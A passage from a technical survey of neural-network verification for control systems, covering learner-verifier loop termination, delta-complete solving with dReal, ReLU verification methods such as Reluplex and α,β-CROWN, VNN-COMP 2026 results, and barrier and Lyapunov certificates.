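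With an optimal verifier, Boetius and colleagues prove termination for models whose worst case is always at a corner of the input set. These include linear regression, linear support vector machines and deep networks without nonlinear units, provided that the inputs form a bounded polytope and the specification is linear. They also include a single ReLU or sigmoid unit on a box of inputs. If one input varies and the others stay fixed, the output of such a unit only rises or only falls, so any worst case can be moved to a corner, one coordinate at a time, without reducing the violation. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. Although the set of inputs is infinite, the verifier can return only finitely many counterexamples, so the proof for finitely many cases applies.

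This argument fails for a network with a hidden layer, because the worst case can lie anywhere inside the box and moves when the weights change. Boetius and colleagues could not settle whether the loop always ends for a neural network on a bounded input set, even with an optimal verifier. By the margin argument, the loop must end if the weights stay within fixed bounds and the learner has a margin, even with an early-exit verifier. The difficulty therefore lies with learners that only just satisfy their list.

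They do show that termination can fail if either condition is missing. The parameter that drifts towards 1/2 is a counterexample for early-exit verifiers, and it involves nothing more complicated than a linear model. For unbounded inputs, they construct a small ReLU network with the condition

max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1 for every real x,

and a cost of max(0, −θ). The only correct values are θ ≤ −1, and the cheapest is −1. The learner starts with a θ of zero or more, where the cost is zero. The worst violations are then at any x ≥ θ. To satisfy such an x at no cost, the learner has to raise θ to at least x + 1, and the verifier answers with a larger x. The candidates run off to infinity, away from the solution, although every counterexample is as strong as possible.

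None of this caused trouble in experiments. Boetius and colleagues modified one verifier so that it could run in either mode, and repaired networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system has 45 networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, and 34 of them violated a property about distant, slow intruders. Within three hours, the loop repaired 28 of the 34 with the optimal verifier and all 34 with early exit. On 50 repair tasks for a network that reads handwritten digits, it succeeded on 96% with the optimal verifier and 100% with early exit. The optimal verifier usually needed fewer rounds, but it generally spent more time looking for the worst violation than it saved by running fewer rounds.

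The failures came from timeouts or from a learner that could not remove the counterexamples on its list. No run had an unusually high number of rounds, probably in part because the learner required a margin of 10⁻⁴. The tests cover only the outputs of single networks, and results could differ for specifications about a whole run of a closed loop.

A falsifier can do part of the search for counterexamples. For the digit network, Boetius and colleagues first used a gradient-based attack and used the verifier only when the attack found no more. This combination was the fastest method in 70% of the tasks, compared with 26% for the early-exit verifier alone. On the ACAS Xu networks, the same attack generally found no counterexamples, although every network had some.

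### Counterexamples and memory

The failure of early-exit verifiers does not contradict an older theorem by Jha and Seshia, because the theorem applies to a different setting. They prove that a learner can identify exactly the same classes of programs whether the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples or always returns the smallest. They represent a program by a set of natural numbers, one for each of its behaviours, and allow infinitely many programs. Besides counterexamples, the learner receives a stream of correct behaviours. It succeeds if it settles on the right program after finitely many examples, even if it cannot tell that it has done so.

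If the verifier in this setting returns 50 as a counterexample, the learner can find the smallest one by asking about the behaviours 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 50. There are infinitely many real numbers between any two, so a learner over the reals cannot make up for weak counterexamples by checking every smaller value.

In Jha and Seshia's theory, limits on counterexample size do affect which classes of programs a learner can identify. Some tools search for counterexamples only up to a fixed size B, such as runs of at most B steps. A learner using such a tool cannot distinguish programs that differ only beyond B, so it can identify strictly fewer classes. Jha and Seshia also consider a verifier that returns only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct behaviour seen so far, which resembles simulating a design for as long as its longest known good run. If the correct behaviours are the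 numbers from 0 to i, every incorrect one is larger, so this verifier never returns a counterexample.

For a learner with unlimited memory, that last restriction only reduces the set of classes it can identify. With finite memory, neither verifier is better in all cases. A finite-memory learner can identify some classes only with the restricted verifier, because it can infer how large the earlier examples were from the point at which the verifier stops returning counterexamples. It can use this to reconstruct examples it had to discard. All these results concern convergence over the natural numbers and give no bound on the number of rounds.

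### Decidability over the real numbers

An exact learner and a complete verifier need solvers that always finish, and whether such solvers exist depends on the functions in the formula. If φ contains only polynomials, the exact elimination methods mentioned earlier can decide the whole exists-forall formula without a loop. They remove the quantified variables one at a time and leave an equivalent condition on the others. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0, and in the running example, removing x and w leaves 0.3 ≤ k ≤ 2.1. These methods also work for ReLU networks, because max(0, z) is always either 0 or z, and both are polynomials.

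The standard algorithm for this is cylindrical algebraic decomposition, whose running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ grows from 65,536 at n = 4 to about 4.3 billion at n = 5 and about 18 billion billion at n = 6. This makes the algorithm impractical for a controller with thousands of weights.

Models of pendulums, wheels and aircraft also contain sines and cosines, which make the problem undecidable over unbounded domains. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is an integer, so a formula with sines can express the claim that a polynomial equation has an integer solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation.

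This argument does not apply on a bounded domain, which contains only finitely many whole numbers. Exact comparison is still a problem there, because a program that can only approximate its functions can never confirm that two values are exactly equal. For k = 0.3, the worst next state is exactly 1. If the plant contained a sine instead of a simple product, any approximation of that state would be an interval around 1, and the program could not decide whether |x′| ≤ 1.

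### A procedure that is correct up to a tolerance

Kong and colleagues avoid these borderline cases by accepting a tolerance δ. They write every constraint as f ≥ 0, then define its *δ-weakening* as f ≥ −δ and its *δ-strengthening* as f ≥ δ. In the running example f is 1 − |x′|, so with δ = 0.01 the weakening loosens the limit to 1.01 and the strengthening tightens it to 0.99. A procedure is *delta-complete* if it always stops and correctly answers either "unsat", meaning the original formula has no solution, or "delta-sat", meaning the weakened formula has one. If only the weakened formula has a solution, both answers are correct and the procedure may give either.

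The procedure works with boxes of candidates, where a box consists of one interval for each unknown parameter. In the example, one such box is 0 ≤ k ≤ 4. A solver looks for a k in the box and a case that this k violates, and finds, say, k = 0 with x = 1 and w = 0.1. As in the earlier three-round run, this case allows only 0.3 ≤ k ≤ 2.3, so the procedure cuts the box to that range. The case x = 1, w = −0.1 cuts it further, to 0.3 ≤ k ≤ 2.1. If a condition allows alternatives, the procedure cuts the box separately for each one and keeps the smallest box that contains all the results.

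When counterexamples no longer shrink a box, the procedure splits it in half and treats each half separately. It discards empty boxes, and if none is left the answer is "unsat". If a box survives and is so small that the values of f in it vary by no more than δ, the answer is "delta-sat". The counterexamples work as in CEGIS, but the procedure keeps no list of them and no single candidate. It records what it has learned only in the shape of the boxes. It must stop because every step either cuts a box or halves it, and it doesn't need to consider boxes below a certain size. An endless approach to k = 0.3 would end here as soon as the remaining interval was short enough.

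The search for a counterexample is also over the reals, so it needs its own tolerance, δ′. A solver that looks for f < 0 with tolerance δ′ may return a point where f is slightly positive, and this spurious counterexample removes nothing from the box. The procedure would then keep splitting boxes until one was small enough, and return it as "delta-sat" even if every candidate in it was badly wrong.

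Kong and colleagues solve this by searching for a larger violation, f ≤ −ε. There are two outcomes to consider.

- If the solver returns a case, its tolerance guarantees only that f ≤ −ε + δ′. This is a true violation if δ′ < ε.
- If the solver finds nothing, then f ≥ −ε in every case and for every candidate in the box. This is within the promised tolerance if ε < δ.

So the tolerances must satisfy δ′ < ε < δ. Kong and colleagues used ε = 0.99δ and δ′ = 0.98δ in their experiments. With δ = 0.01 in the running example, the solver would look for |x′| ≥ 1.0099. Any case it returned would have |x′| of at least 1.0001, and if it found none, |x′| would stay below 1.01.

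The proof of delta-completeness requires three properties of the basic step that cuts a box using a single constraint. The step must never enlarge the box, it must never discard a true solution, and any small box it leaves must contain only points that nearly satisfy the constraint. Kong and colleagues show that cuts made with counterexamples have all three properties. The strengthening by ε guarantees the third.

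### What the two answers prove

The same two answers have opposite uses in synthesis and in verification.

| Question for the solver | "Unsat" proves | "Delta-sat" proves |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a k that works for every x and w? | No k works. | Some k works if the limit is looser by δ. |
| Is there an x and a w for which this k fails? | This k works in every case. | This k fails somewhere, or comes within δ of failing. |

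In synthesis, a controller returned with a "delta-sat" answer may violate the condition by up to δ, which can make it unsafe. With δ = 0.01, the weakened condition in the example holds for 0.29 ≤ k ≤ 2.11, so the solver may return the unsafe k = 0.29. Requiring |x′| ≤ 0.99 from the start fixes this. A "delta-sat" answer then guarantees |x′| ≤ 1, while "unsat" means only that no controller meets the tighter limit.

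Verification relies on the answer "unsat", which is exact despite the solver's tolerance δ. A "delta-sat" answer, however, can be a false alarm. For k = 0.31, the worst next state is 0.99, so no case gives |x′| > 1. With δ = 0.02, the solver may still answer "delta-sat" and return x = 1, w = 0.1. With δ = 0.005, it must answer "unsat", because no case comes that close to the limit. For k = 0.3, the worst next state lies exactly on the limit, so no tolerance is small enough to guarantee a proof. A loop that uses such a solver should therefore look for controllers that leave some margin, and it can evaluate each reported counterexample directly to check whether the violation is real.

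### Two Lyapunov functions

Kong and colleagues built the procedure into dReal, an open-source solver for nonlinear formulas, and tested it by searching for *Lyapunov functions*, which decrease along every run and so prove convergence. Earlier work had used dReal only to check candidate functions found through simulation, but here one exists-forall formula covered both the search and the check. Both test systems had fixed dynamics, and for each the solver had to find three coefficients of a quadratic function.

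The first system is a damped pendulum with angle x₁ and angular velocity x₂. The angle changes at the rate x₂, and the velocity at the rate −sin x₁ − x₂. With δ = 0.05, the solver took about 44 seconds on a 2017 laptop to find

v = 40.6843x₁x₂ + 35.6870x₁² + 84.3906x₂².

The formula covers states where x₁² + x₂² is between 0.01 and 1. This excludes a small disc around the resting position, where v and its rate of change both go to zero and any tolerance would exceed them. The formula also requires a margin of 0.5, ten times the tolerance, so a "delta-sat" answer still implies that v is positive and decreasing. Strictly, the weakening also applies to the region's boundaries, so the answer covers only values of x₁² + x₂² between 0.06 and 0.95.

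For this function a short calculation closes the gap. Write sin x₁ as s·x₁. The rate of change of v is then

−40.68s·x₁² + (30.69 − 168.78s)·x₁x₂ − 128.10x₂²,

which is negative at every state except zero as long as s lies between 0.04 and 1.06. For angles up to 1 radian, s is between 0.84 and 1.

The second system, a damped Mathieu oscillator, has a stiffness that varies with time, so that x₂ changes at the rate −x₂ − (2 + sin t)x₁. In about 27 seconds the solver found

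V = 54.6950x₁x₂ + 90.2849x₁² + 50.5376x₂².

This formula has no margin, so "delta-sat" alone would allow V to increase slightly. The formula also covers only times t from 0.1 to 1. The same kind of calculation confirms that V decreases in that period. But the stiffness keeps rising until t = π/2, about 1.57, when V increases at a rate of about 0.8 at the state x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = −0.8, so V satisfies the formula but is not a Lyapunov function for the oscillator over all time.

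Both searches had three unknown coefficients and at most three universally quantified variables. The optimisation problems in the same paper give an idea of how solving time grows with dimension. For one standard test function, going from two dimensions to four raised the time from 0.058 to 8.2 seconds. With the local search for larger violations switched on, the times fell to 0.005 and 0.19 seconds, but the increase was still about fortyfold. Splitting boxes is infeasible with thousands of weights, so for neural controllers, exact or delta-complete solvers usually only check a network whose weights are already fixed.

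## Checking a fixed neural network for every input

Several methods can check a network whose weights are fixed, and the running controller with k = 1 is small enough to show how each one works. Written as a network, it is

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

so that x′ = 1.2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + w. The two units together equal −x, which leaves x′ = 0.2x + w. For |x| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.1, the largest possible x′ is therefore 0.3, well below the limit of 1. A verifier has to reach some such bound from the version with two nonlinear units. It is enough to follow the upper limit, because reversing the signs of x and w turns it into the lower one.

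### Splitting into cases

The two units output p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x). Fixing which units are on makes the network linear, and the search for a violation becomes a *linear program*, which is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Computers routinely solve linear programs with thousands of variables. Two units have four on-off patterns.

| Pattern | States where it occurs | Largest x′ |
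|---|---|---|
| p on, q off | x ≥ 0 | 0.3 |
| p off, q on | x ≤ 0 | 0.1 |
| both on, or both off | x = 0 only | 0.1 |

No pattern allows x′ > 1, which completes the proof. But n units have 2ⁿ patterns, so a practical method has to avoid trying them all.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, such as dReal, combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure that handles the arithmetic. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, adapted this idea to ReLU networks by delaying those choices as long as possible. It first ignores the link between each unit's input and output, and uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to find values that satisfy the remaining constraints.

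In the example, simplex might return x = 1, p = 0, q = 0 and w = 0, which gives x′ = 1.2. This looks like a violation, but p should be ReLU(1) = 1. Reluplex corrects p, and x′ falls to 0.2. Simplex may then raise q to 0.9 to bring x′ back above 1, but q should be ReLU(−1) = 0. Such repairs can repeat without end, so after a set number of repairs to one unit, Reluplex splits on that unit and solves the "on" and "off" cases as separate problems. In larger networks, many units never need a split. Reluplex's successor, Marabou (2019), also computes bounds across the whole network and can divide the input set among several processors.

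SMT solvers also record any combination of choices they find to be impossible and never try it again. In the example, p and q cannot both be on except at x = 0, and in a larger network that fact would rule out a quarter of all patterns. NeuralSAT, a current tool, combines this technique with quickly computed bounds on the network's values.

### Mixed-integer programming

A *mixed-integer program* is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input z of a unit lies between l and h, with l < 0 < h. A variable s that is either 0 or 1 then describes the unit's output y exactly:

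y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·s, y ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

If s is 1, these inequalities force y = z, and if s is 0, they force y = 0. The solver first lets s take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program. This relaxed problem includes every true behaviour of the network and some false ones, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. In the example, both l and h have absolute value 1, and the relaxed maximum is x′ = 0.6, at x = 0 with p = 0 and q = 0.5. The real network has q = 0 at x = 0, so this point is spurious, but the proof is already complete because 0.6 is less than 1. If the bound were too high, the solver would solve two smaller problems, one with a chosen s fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1.

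The result depends heavily on l and h. If the only known bounds on each unit's input were −10 and 10, the same relaxation would give 5.1 instead of 0.6. α,β-CROWN, the tool with the best recent results, uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks, after computing tight values of l and h by other means.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given which ReLUs are on and off for some counterexample, a linear program can find a counterexample with that pattern in polynomial time.

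For the other half, one has to show that a ReLU network can encode a problem already known to be NP-hard. The usual choice is 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", all of which must be true. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true. The unit

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

outputs 1 if x₂ is true and the other two are false, which is the one assignment that breaks this clause. It outputs 0 for the other seven. Every clause gets a unit of this kind, and the formula is true exactly when all of them output 0.

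The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, however. If every variable is ½, all the clause units output 0, even for a formula that no true-or-false assignment satisfies. Two more hidden units per variable rule out these intermediate values. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the specification can require the sum of these expressions over all variables to be zero. A formula with v variables and c clauses therefore becomes a network with v inputs and one hidden layer of c + 2v units. An algorithm that verified every such network in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does.

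The theorem is about the hardest cases, and many practical cases are easier. Ladner and colleagues describe a test set that encodes 100 random formulas in this way, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables each. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 correctly.

### Bounding the output

Guaranteed bounds on the output often make it unnecessary to check cases separately. The simplest come from *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with an interval. For x between −1 and 1, the term 1.2x is at most 1.2, −ReLU(x) is at most 0, ReLU(−x) is at most 1 and w is at most 0.1. Adding these gives an upper bound of 2.3, which is correct but too loose to show that the sum stays within a limit of 1. The bound is loose because it uses x = 1 in the first term and x = −1 in the third.

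*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of x by enclosing each nonlinear operation between two straight lines. For a unit whose input z runs from l to h, with l < 0 < h, the upper line is h(z − l)/(h − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. The lower line is az, and any slope a from 0 to 1 is valid. An upper bound on x′ needs the lower line for ReLU(x), which enters with a minus sign, and the upper line for ReLU(−x), which is (1 − x)/2. Substituting them gives

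x′ ≤ 1.2x − ax + (1 − x)/2 + w = (0.7 − a)x + 0.5 + w.

The terms in x now partly cancel. Over the allowed range, the right-hand side is at most |0.7 − a| + 0.6.

| Method | Upper bound on x′ | Proves \|x′\| ≤ 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2.3 | no |
| Linear bounds, a = 0 | 1.3 | no |
| Linear bounds, a = 1 | 0.9 | yes |
| Linear bounds, a = 0.7 | 0.6 | yes |
| Linear bounds after a split at x = 0 | 0.3 (exact) | yes |

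With the best slope, the linear bound equals the maximum of the relaxed mixed-integer program, without solving a linear program. α,β-CROWN finds good slopes (the "α" in its name) by gradient ascent. Gradient methods are safe here, unlike in the learner, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound and a poor choice only loosens it.

### The whole closed loop as one graph

The cancellation happens only when the plant and the controller are in the same calculation. The controller's output lies between −1 and 1, and no verifier can narrow that range because the controller reaches both ends. Bounding the controller separately and then adding its maximum to the plant gives 1.2 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.3 again. α,β-CROWN therefore works on a *computation graph*, which breaks an expression into elementary steps such as additions, products and ReLUs. The graph can contain the plant, the controller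 and the condition to be proved.

Each type of step needs its own pair of bounding lines, and Li and colleagues give several. Weighted sums are already linear, so their bounds are exact. For sin x with x between 0 and 1, the curve bends downwards, so the chord between its ends lies below it and any tangent lies above it. With the tangent at the midpoint, the two lines are at most 0.077 apart. Cutting the interval in half reduces this to 0.023 or less. For a product xy, if lₓ and l_y are lower limits of x and y, then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives a lower bound on xy that is linear in x and y.

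The calculation works backwards through the graph from the output, replacing each step with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the step's coefficient, until only the inputs remain. One pass takes about as much computation as computing a gradient in training. In a network with several layers, the verifier also needs the limits l and h for every hidden unit. It can find them by treating each unit as the output and repeating the procedure on the part of the graph before it.

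In continuous time, the condition often includes a network's gradient as well as its value. Li and colleagues add the steps of the gradient calculation to the graph and bound them in the same way. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gradient layer by layer. The gradient is a product with one factor for each layer, and the method encloses these products with the same linear bounds as for xy. It accepts most common activation functions, whereas earlier branch-and-bound methods for such conditions handled only ReLU networks, whose gradients are simple. Vertovec and colleagues report that it verifies larger networks than SMT-based methods can.

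### Branch and bound

If the bound is too loose, the verifier cuts the input set into smaller boxes and bounds each one separately, a method called *branch and bound*. The verifier is done with any box whose bound proves the condition, and it cuts the others again. In the example, after a cut at x = 0, neither unit can switch inside a box, so both are exactly linear there, and the bounds are 0.3 on one side and 0.1 on the other.

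Interval arithmetic also succeeds once the boxes are small enough. On any box that does not cross zero, its bound exceeds the true maximum by exactly the width of the box in x. Four boxes of width 0.5 give bounds of at most 0.8, which is enough. The number of boxes needed depends on the safety margin. For k = 0.31, where the worst next state is 0.99, interval arithmetic needs boxes no wider than 0.032 near x = 1, while linear bounds still need only the cut at zero.

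Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing which side of the box to cut. The first cuts the longest side. The second multiplies each side's width by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cuts the side with the largest product. They usually prefer the second rule, though it does not always help. In the example with a = 0.7, the bound is x′ ≤ 0.5 + w, so the coefficient of x is zero. If the limit were 0.5 instead of 1, the second rule would cut w, although the bound is already exact in w, and would never cut x as long as the slope stayed at 0.7. The first rule would cut x at once and finish the proof.

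Instead of cutting the inputs, the verifier can split on a hidden unit and treat "on" and "off" separately, as Reluplex does. The resulting regions are not boxes, because "this unit is off" is a condition on a value deep inside the network. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to multipliers that bring such conditions into the linear bound. Take the half where x ≤ 0 and x′ = 0.2x + w. Over the full range from −1 to 1, this formula gives a bound of 0.3. Since x ≤ 0, adding −βx for any β ≥ 0 can only raise the right-hand side, so

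x′ ≤ (0.2 − β)x + w,

and β = 0.2 gives 0.1, the true maximum for that half. Like the slopes, the multipliers can take any permitted value without making the bound wrong.

Splitting on whether each ReLU unit is active or inactive is complete in principle, because n units have at most 2ⁿ activation patterns and each pattern leaves a linear program. Splitting the input region into smaller boxes is not guaranteed to reach an answer when the controller has no margin, as with k = 0.3.

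These calculations suit graphics processors (GPUs), which perform the same operation on large amounts of data at once. α,β-CROWN can compute bounds for tens of thousands of boxes together. SMT and mixed-integer solvers make little use of this hardware, which Li and colleagues regard as a main reason these solvers scale poorly.

α,β-CROWN usually works in three stages. First, a falsifier starts from many inputs at once and follows the gradient towards a violation, moving back inside the allowed set after every step. If it finds one, the answer is "falsified", together with the input. If not, the tool computes bounds for the whole set in one pass, and returns "verified" if they are good enough. Only then does it start branch and bound, with further searches for counterexamples inside the smaller boxes. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown". With k = 0.29, the falsifier would find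 the violation at x = 1 without computing any bounds. With k = 1 and good slopes, the second stage proves the condition.

Many conditions combine several inequalities. For example, |x′| ≤ 1 means that x′ ≤ 1 and x′ ≥ −1, and the verifier must prove both on every box. For an implication such as "if the state is in region A, then g ≤ 0", the verifier only needs to prove on each box either that the state is outside A or that g ≤ 0. Implications are useful in control because the verifier accepts only boxes as input sets, while the sets that matter for safety usually have curved edges.

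### How the cost grows

Four boxes were enough for interval arithmetic with one state variable. Dividing each of n variables into four intervals gives 4ⁿ boxes, which is 4,096 for six variables and about a trillion for 20. Branch and bound needs fewer boxes because it leaves large ones whole where the condition is easy to prove, but the number still grows exponentially in the worst case. Input splitting therefore suits controllers with a few state variables. For an image with 3,072 values, halving every side once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers of image networks split on the network's units instead.

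The computation needed to split on units depends on how many are undecided. A unit is *undecided* (the usual term is "unstable") if its input is positive at some points in the box and negative at others. Decided units are linear throughout the box and need no split. A network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns, but in a small box only a few units may be undecided.

The number of inputs also limits how many patterns can occur. With two inputs, each unit in a single hidden layer switches on or off along a line. Fifty lines divide the plane into at most 1,276 regions, so at most 1,276 of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) conceivable patterns can occur. With five inputs, the limit is about 2.4 million. For a fixed number of inputs, the limit grows only polynomially with the number of units. This doesn't contradict NP-completeness, because the 3-SAT construction adds an input for every variable.

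Two networks that compute the same function can nevertheless differ in cost. The running controller is an example, because it uses two undecided units for what is really the single linear term −x. A tool called Relusplitter exploits this to make harder tests, by rewriting a network so that it computes the same outputs with more undecided units. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances in the Relusplitter benchmark, while a simple baseline without branching solved 52. (Training can work in the opposite direction and produce networks that are easier to bound.)

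### Results of the 2026 competition

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Each instance is one network with one property and a time limit. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It also won in 2025, when there were seven ranked tools and 16 regular benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

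Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 92%. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 79% and 78%. SuperSimple, a baseline that only searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without branching, solved 46%.

About a third of all instances in the totals come from one benchmark, which tests whether a small sentence classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units is robust. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these instances within the limit of 20 seconds each, and 91% of the remaining instances. The results vary more between individual benchmarks, as the selection in the table shows. Where a benchmark has no stated time limit per instance, the table gives the average from its total time budget.

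| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 6 | 275 | about 30 s | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000–67 million | about 10 min | 32 of 32 |
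| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | about 150,000 | 138 million | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. VGGNet-16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its properties let only one pixel vary, which probably fixes most units as active or inactive. On the traffic-sign networks, which round many of their values to +1 or −1, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties.

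Results on the ACAS Xu networks show how much verification has improved since 2017. The first runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances, and α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in about two seconds.

The organisers also included problems chosen for their difficulty. These came from six image networks trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN had earlier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 cases from these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The competition used 60 of the 60,000 cases, including 18 of the timeouts, and allowed about six minutes for each. α,β-CROWN solved 38, and no other tool solved more than 33.

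The first two rows of the table are the most relevant to controllers. The certificate problems require a property to hold throughout the state space, whereas image benchmarks usually cover small changes to a single picture. Three tools solved all 12 certificate problems. On the quadrotor benchmark, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything, and the other tools found at most nine counterexamples. The plant in that benchmark is a small ReLU network that approximates the quadrotor's equations, so the proofs apply to the approximation.

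### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, and its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10. α,β-CROWN gave one, on the benchmark with planted counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none.

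These counts can include false proofs, because the competition usually accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and answers "verified" if the range it has seen satisfies the property. Its developer describes this method as unsound, but the competition credited it with 204 proofs, including 115 on ACAS Xu. The competition also credited ACT with proving all 200 properties of two small vision transformers, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT may have better bounds for these networks, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

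Rounding makes even counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance in checking them, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns full points but does not lead to a penalty for a tool that reported a proof. A new adaptive cruise control benchmark appears to contain such a case. Of its 50 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 34, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, Vibecheck and PyRAT must each have refuted at least one property that α,β-CROWN proved, yet no tool received a penalty.

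Ladner and colleagues say that, in the longer term, verifiers should have to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. This would help catch false proofs, and a loop that stops when its verifier returns "verified" would no longer depend on the correctness of tens of thousands of lines of GPU code.

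## Certificates that cover all future time with a one-step condition

A network verifier can check several steps of a closed loop at once if the computation graph is *unrolled*, with one copy of the plant and the controller for each step. A proof for N steps does not cover step N + 1. With k = 0.29 and a start at zero, an unrolled proof of |x| ≤ 1 succeeds for 24 steps, but the loop can leave this range at the 25th. Each copy also adds a disturbance and undecided units, so the verifier's bounds tend to loosen as N grows. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, note that methods which follow the set of possible states forward usually reach only a finite horizon, and that their errors may explode.

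A *certificate* avoids this. It is a function V of the state whose value before a step limits its value after the step. If the limit holds for every state and disturbance, induction extends it to all future steps. The search then covers the certificate as well as the controller:

∃θ ∃V ∀x ∀w (one-step condition).

Here w is a single disturbance, not a whole sequence. V is usually a second neural network, so ∃V only adds V's weights to θ, and the learner-verifier loop works as before. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls the conditions on V a *proof rule*. Each type of specification needs its own rule.

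### Barrier functions

For safety, the certificate is a *barrier function* B. Write x′ = g(x, w) for one step of the closed loop with its controller in place. The rule has three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x, w)) ≤ 0 for every allowed w.

The set B ≤ 0 then satisfies the three conditions of the induction rule for loops. It is an *invariant set*, meaning the closed loop never leaves it once inside, and it contains no unsafe state, so no run reaches one.

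A barrier function helps when the permitted set is not invariant. Suppose the permitted set for the example plant is still |x| ≤ 1, but runs start with |x| ≤ 0.5. The controller applies u = −1.2x where |x| ≤ 0.5 but, for lack of training data, applies u = 0 where |x| > 0.6. The next state from x = 1 is then 1.2 + w, so the one-step check fails on the permitted set. The check succeeds with B = |x| − 0.5 because every state with |x| ≤ 0.5 leads to x′ = w, and |w| ≤ 0.1.

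### Lyapunov functions on a sublevel set

To prove convergence to a target state x*, the certificate has to shrink. Leave out the disturbance for now and write x′ = g(x). A discrete-time *Lyapunov function* V is continuous, zero at x* and positive everywhere else. Li and colleagues choose a box D around the target, a level ρ > 0 and a rate κ between 0 and 1. They then require for every x in D that

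either V(x) ≥ ρ, or x′ is in D and V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

If this holds, every run that starts in the *sublevel set* S, the part of D where V < ρ, converges to x*. S is therefore part of the *region of attraction*, the set of all starting states from which runs converge to x*.

For the proof, let x be any point in S. The first alternative is false at x, so x′ is in D and V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ. So x′ is also in S, and the same argument applies at the next step. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it tends to zero. V has a positive minimum on the part of D outside any small ball around x*, so the run must eventually stay inside the ball.

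An example with a weak motor shows why the level ρ matters. Let u = −x, with the motor limited to 0.1 in either direction. For x between 0.1 and 1, the next state is 1.2x − 0.1, which is smaller than x only if x < 0.5. Above 0.5, the state grows without bound. With V = |x|, a check that requires a decrease on the whole box |x| ≤ 1 therefore fails. If the check covers only |x| ≤ ρ with ρ = 0.4, it succeeds for κ = 0.05, because the ratio of x′ to x is at most 0.95. Any ρ below 0.5 works with a small enough κ, but no positive κ works at ρ = 0.5, so this rule can approach the true region of attraction but never prove all of it.

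### Bounded disturbances and the running example

A persistent disturbance can raise V, so the condition needs an allowance for it. Li and colleagues use

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

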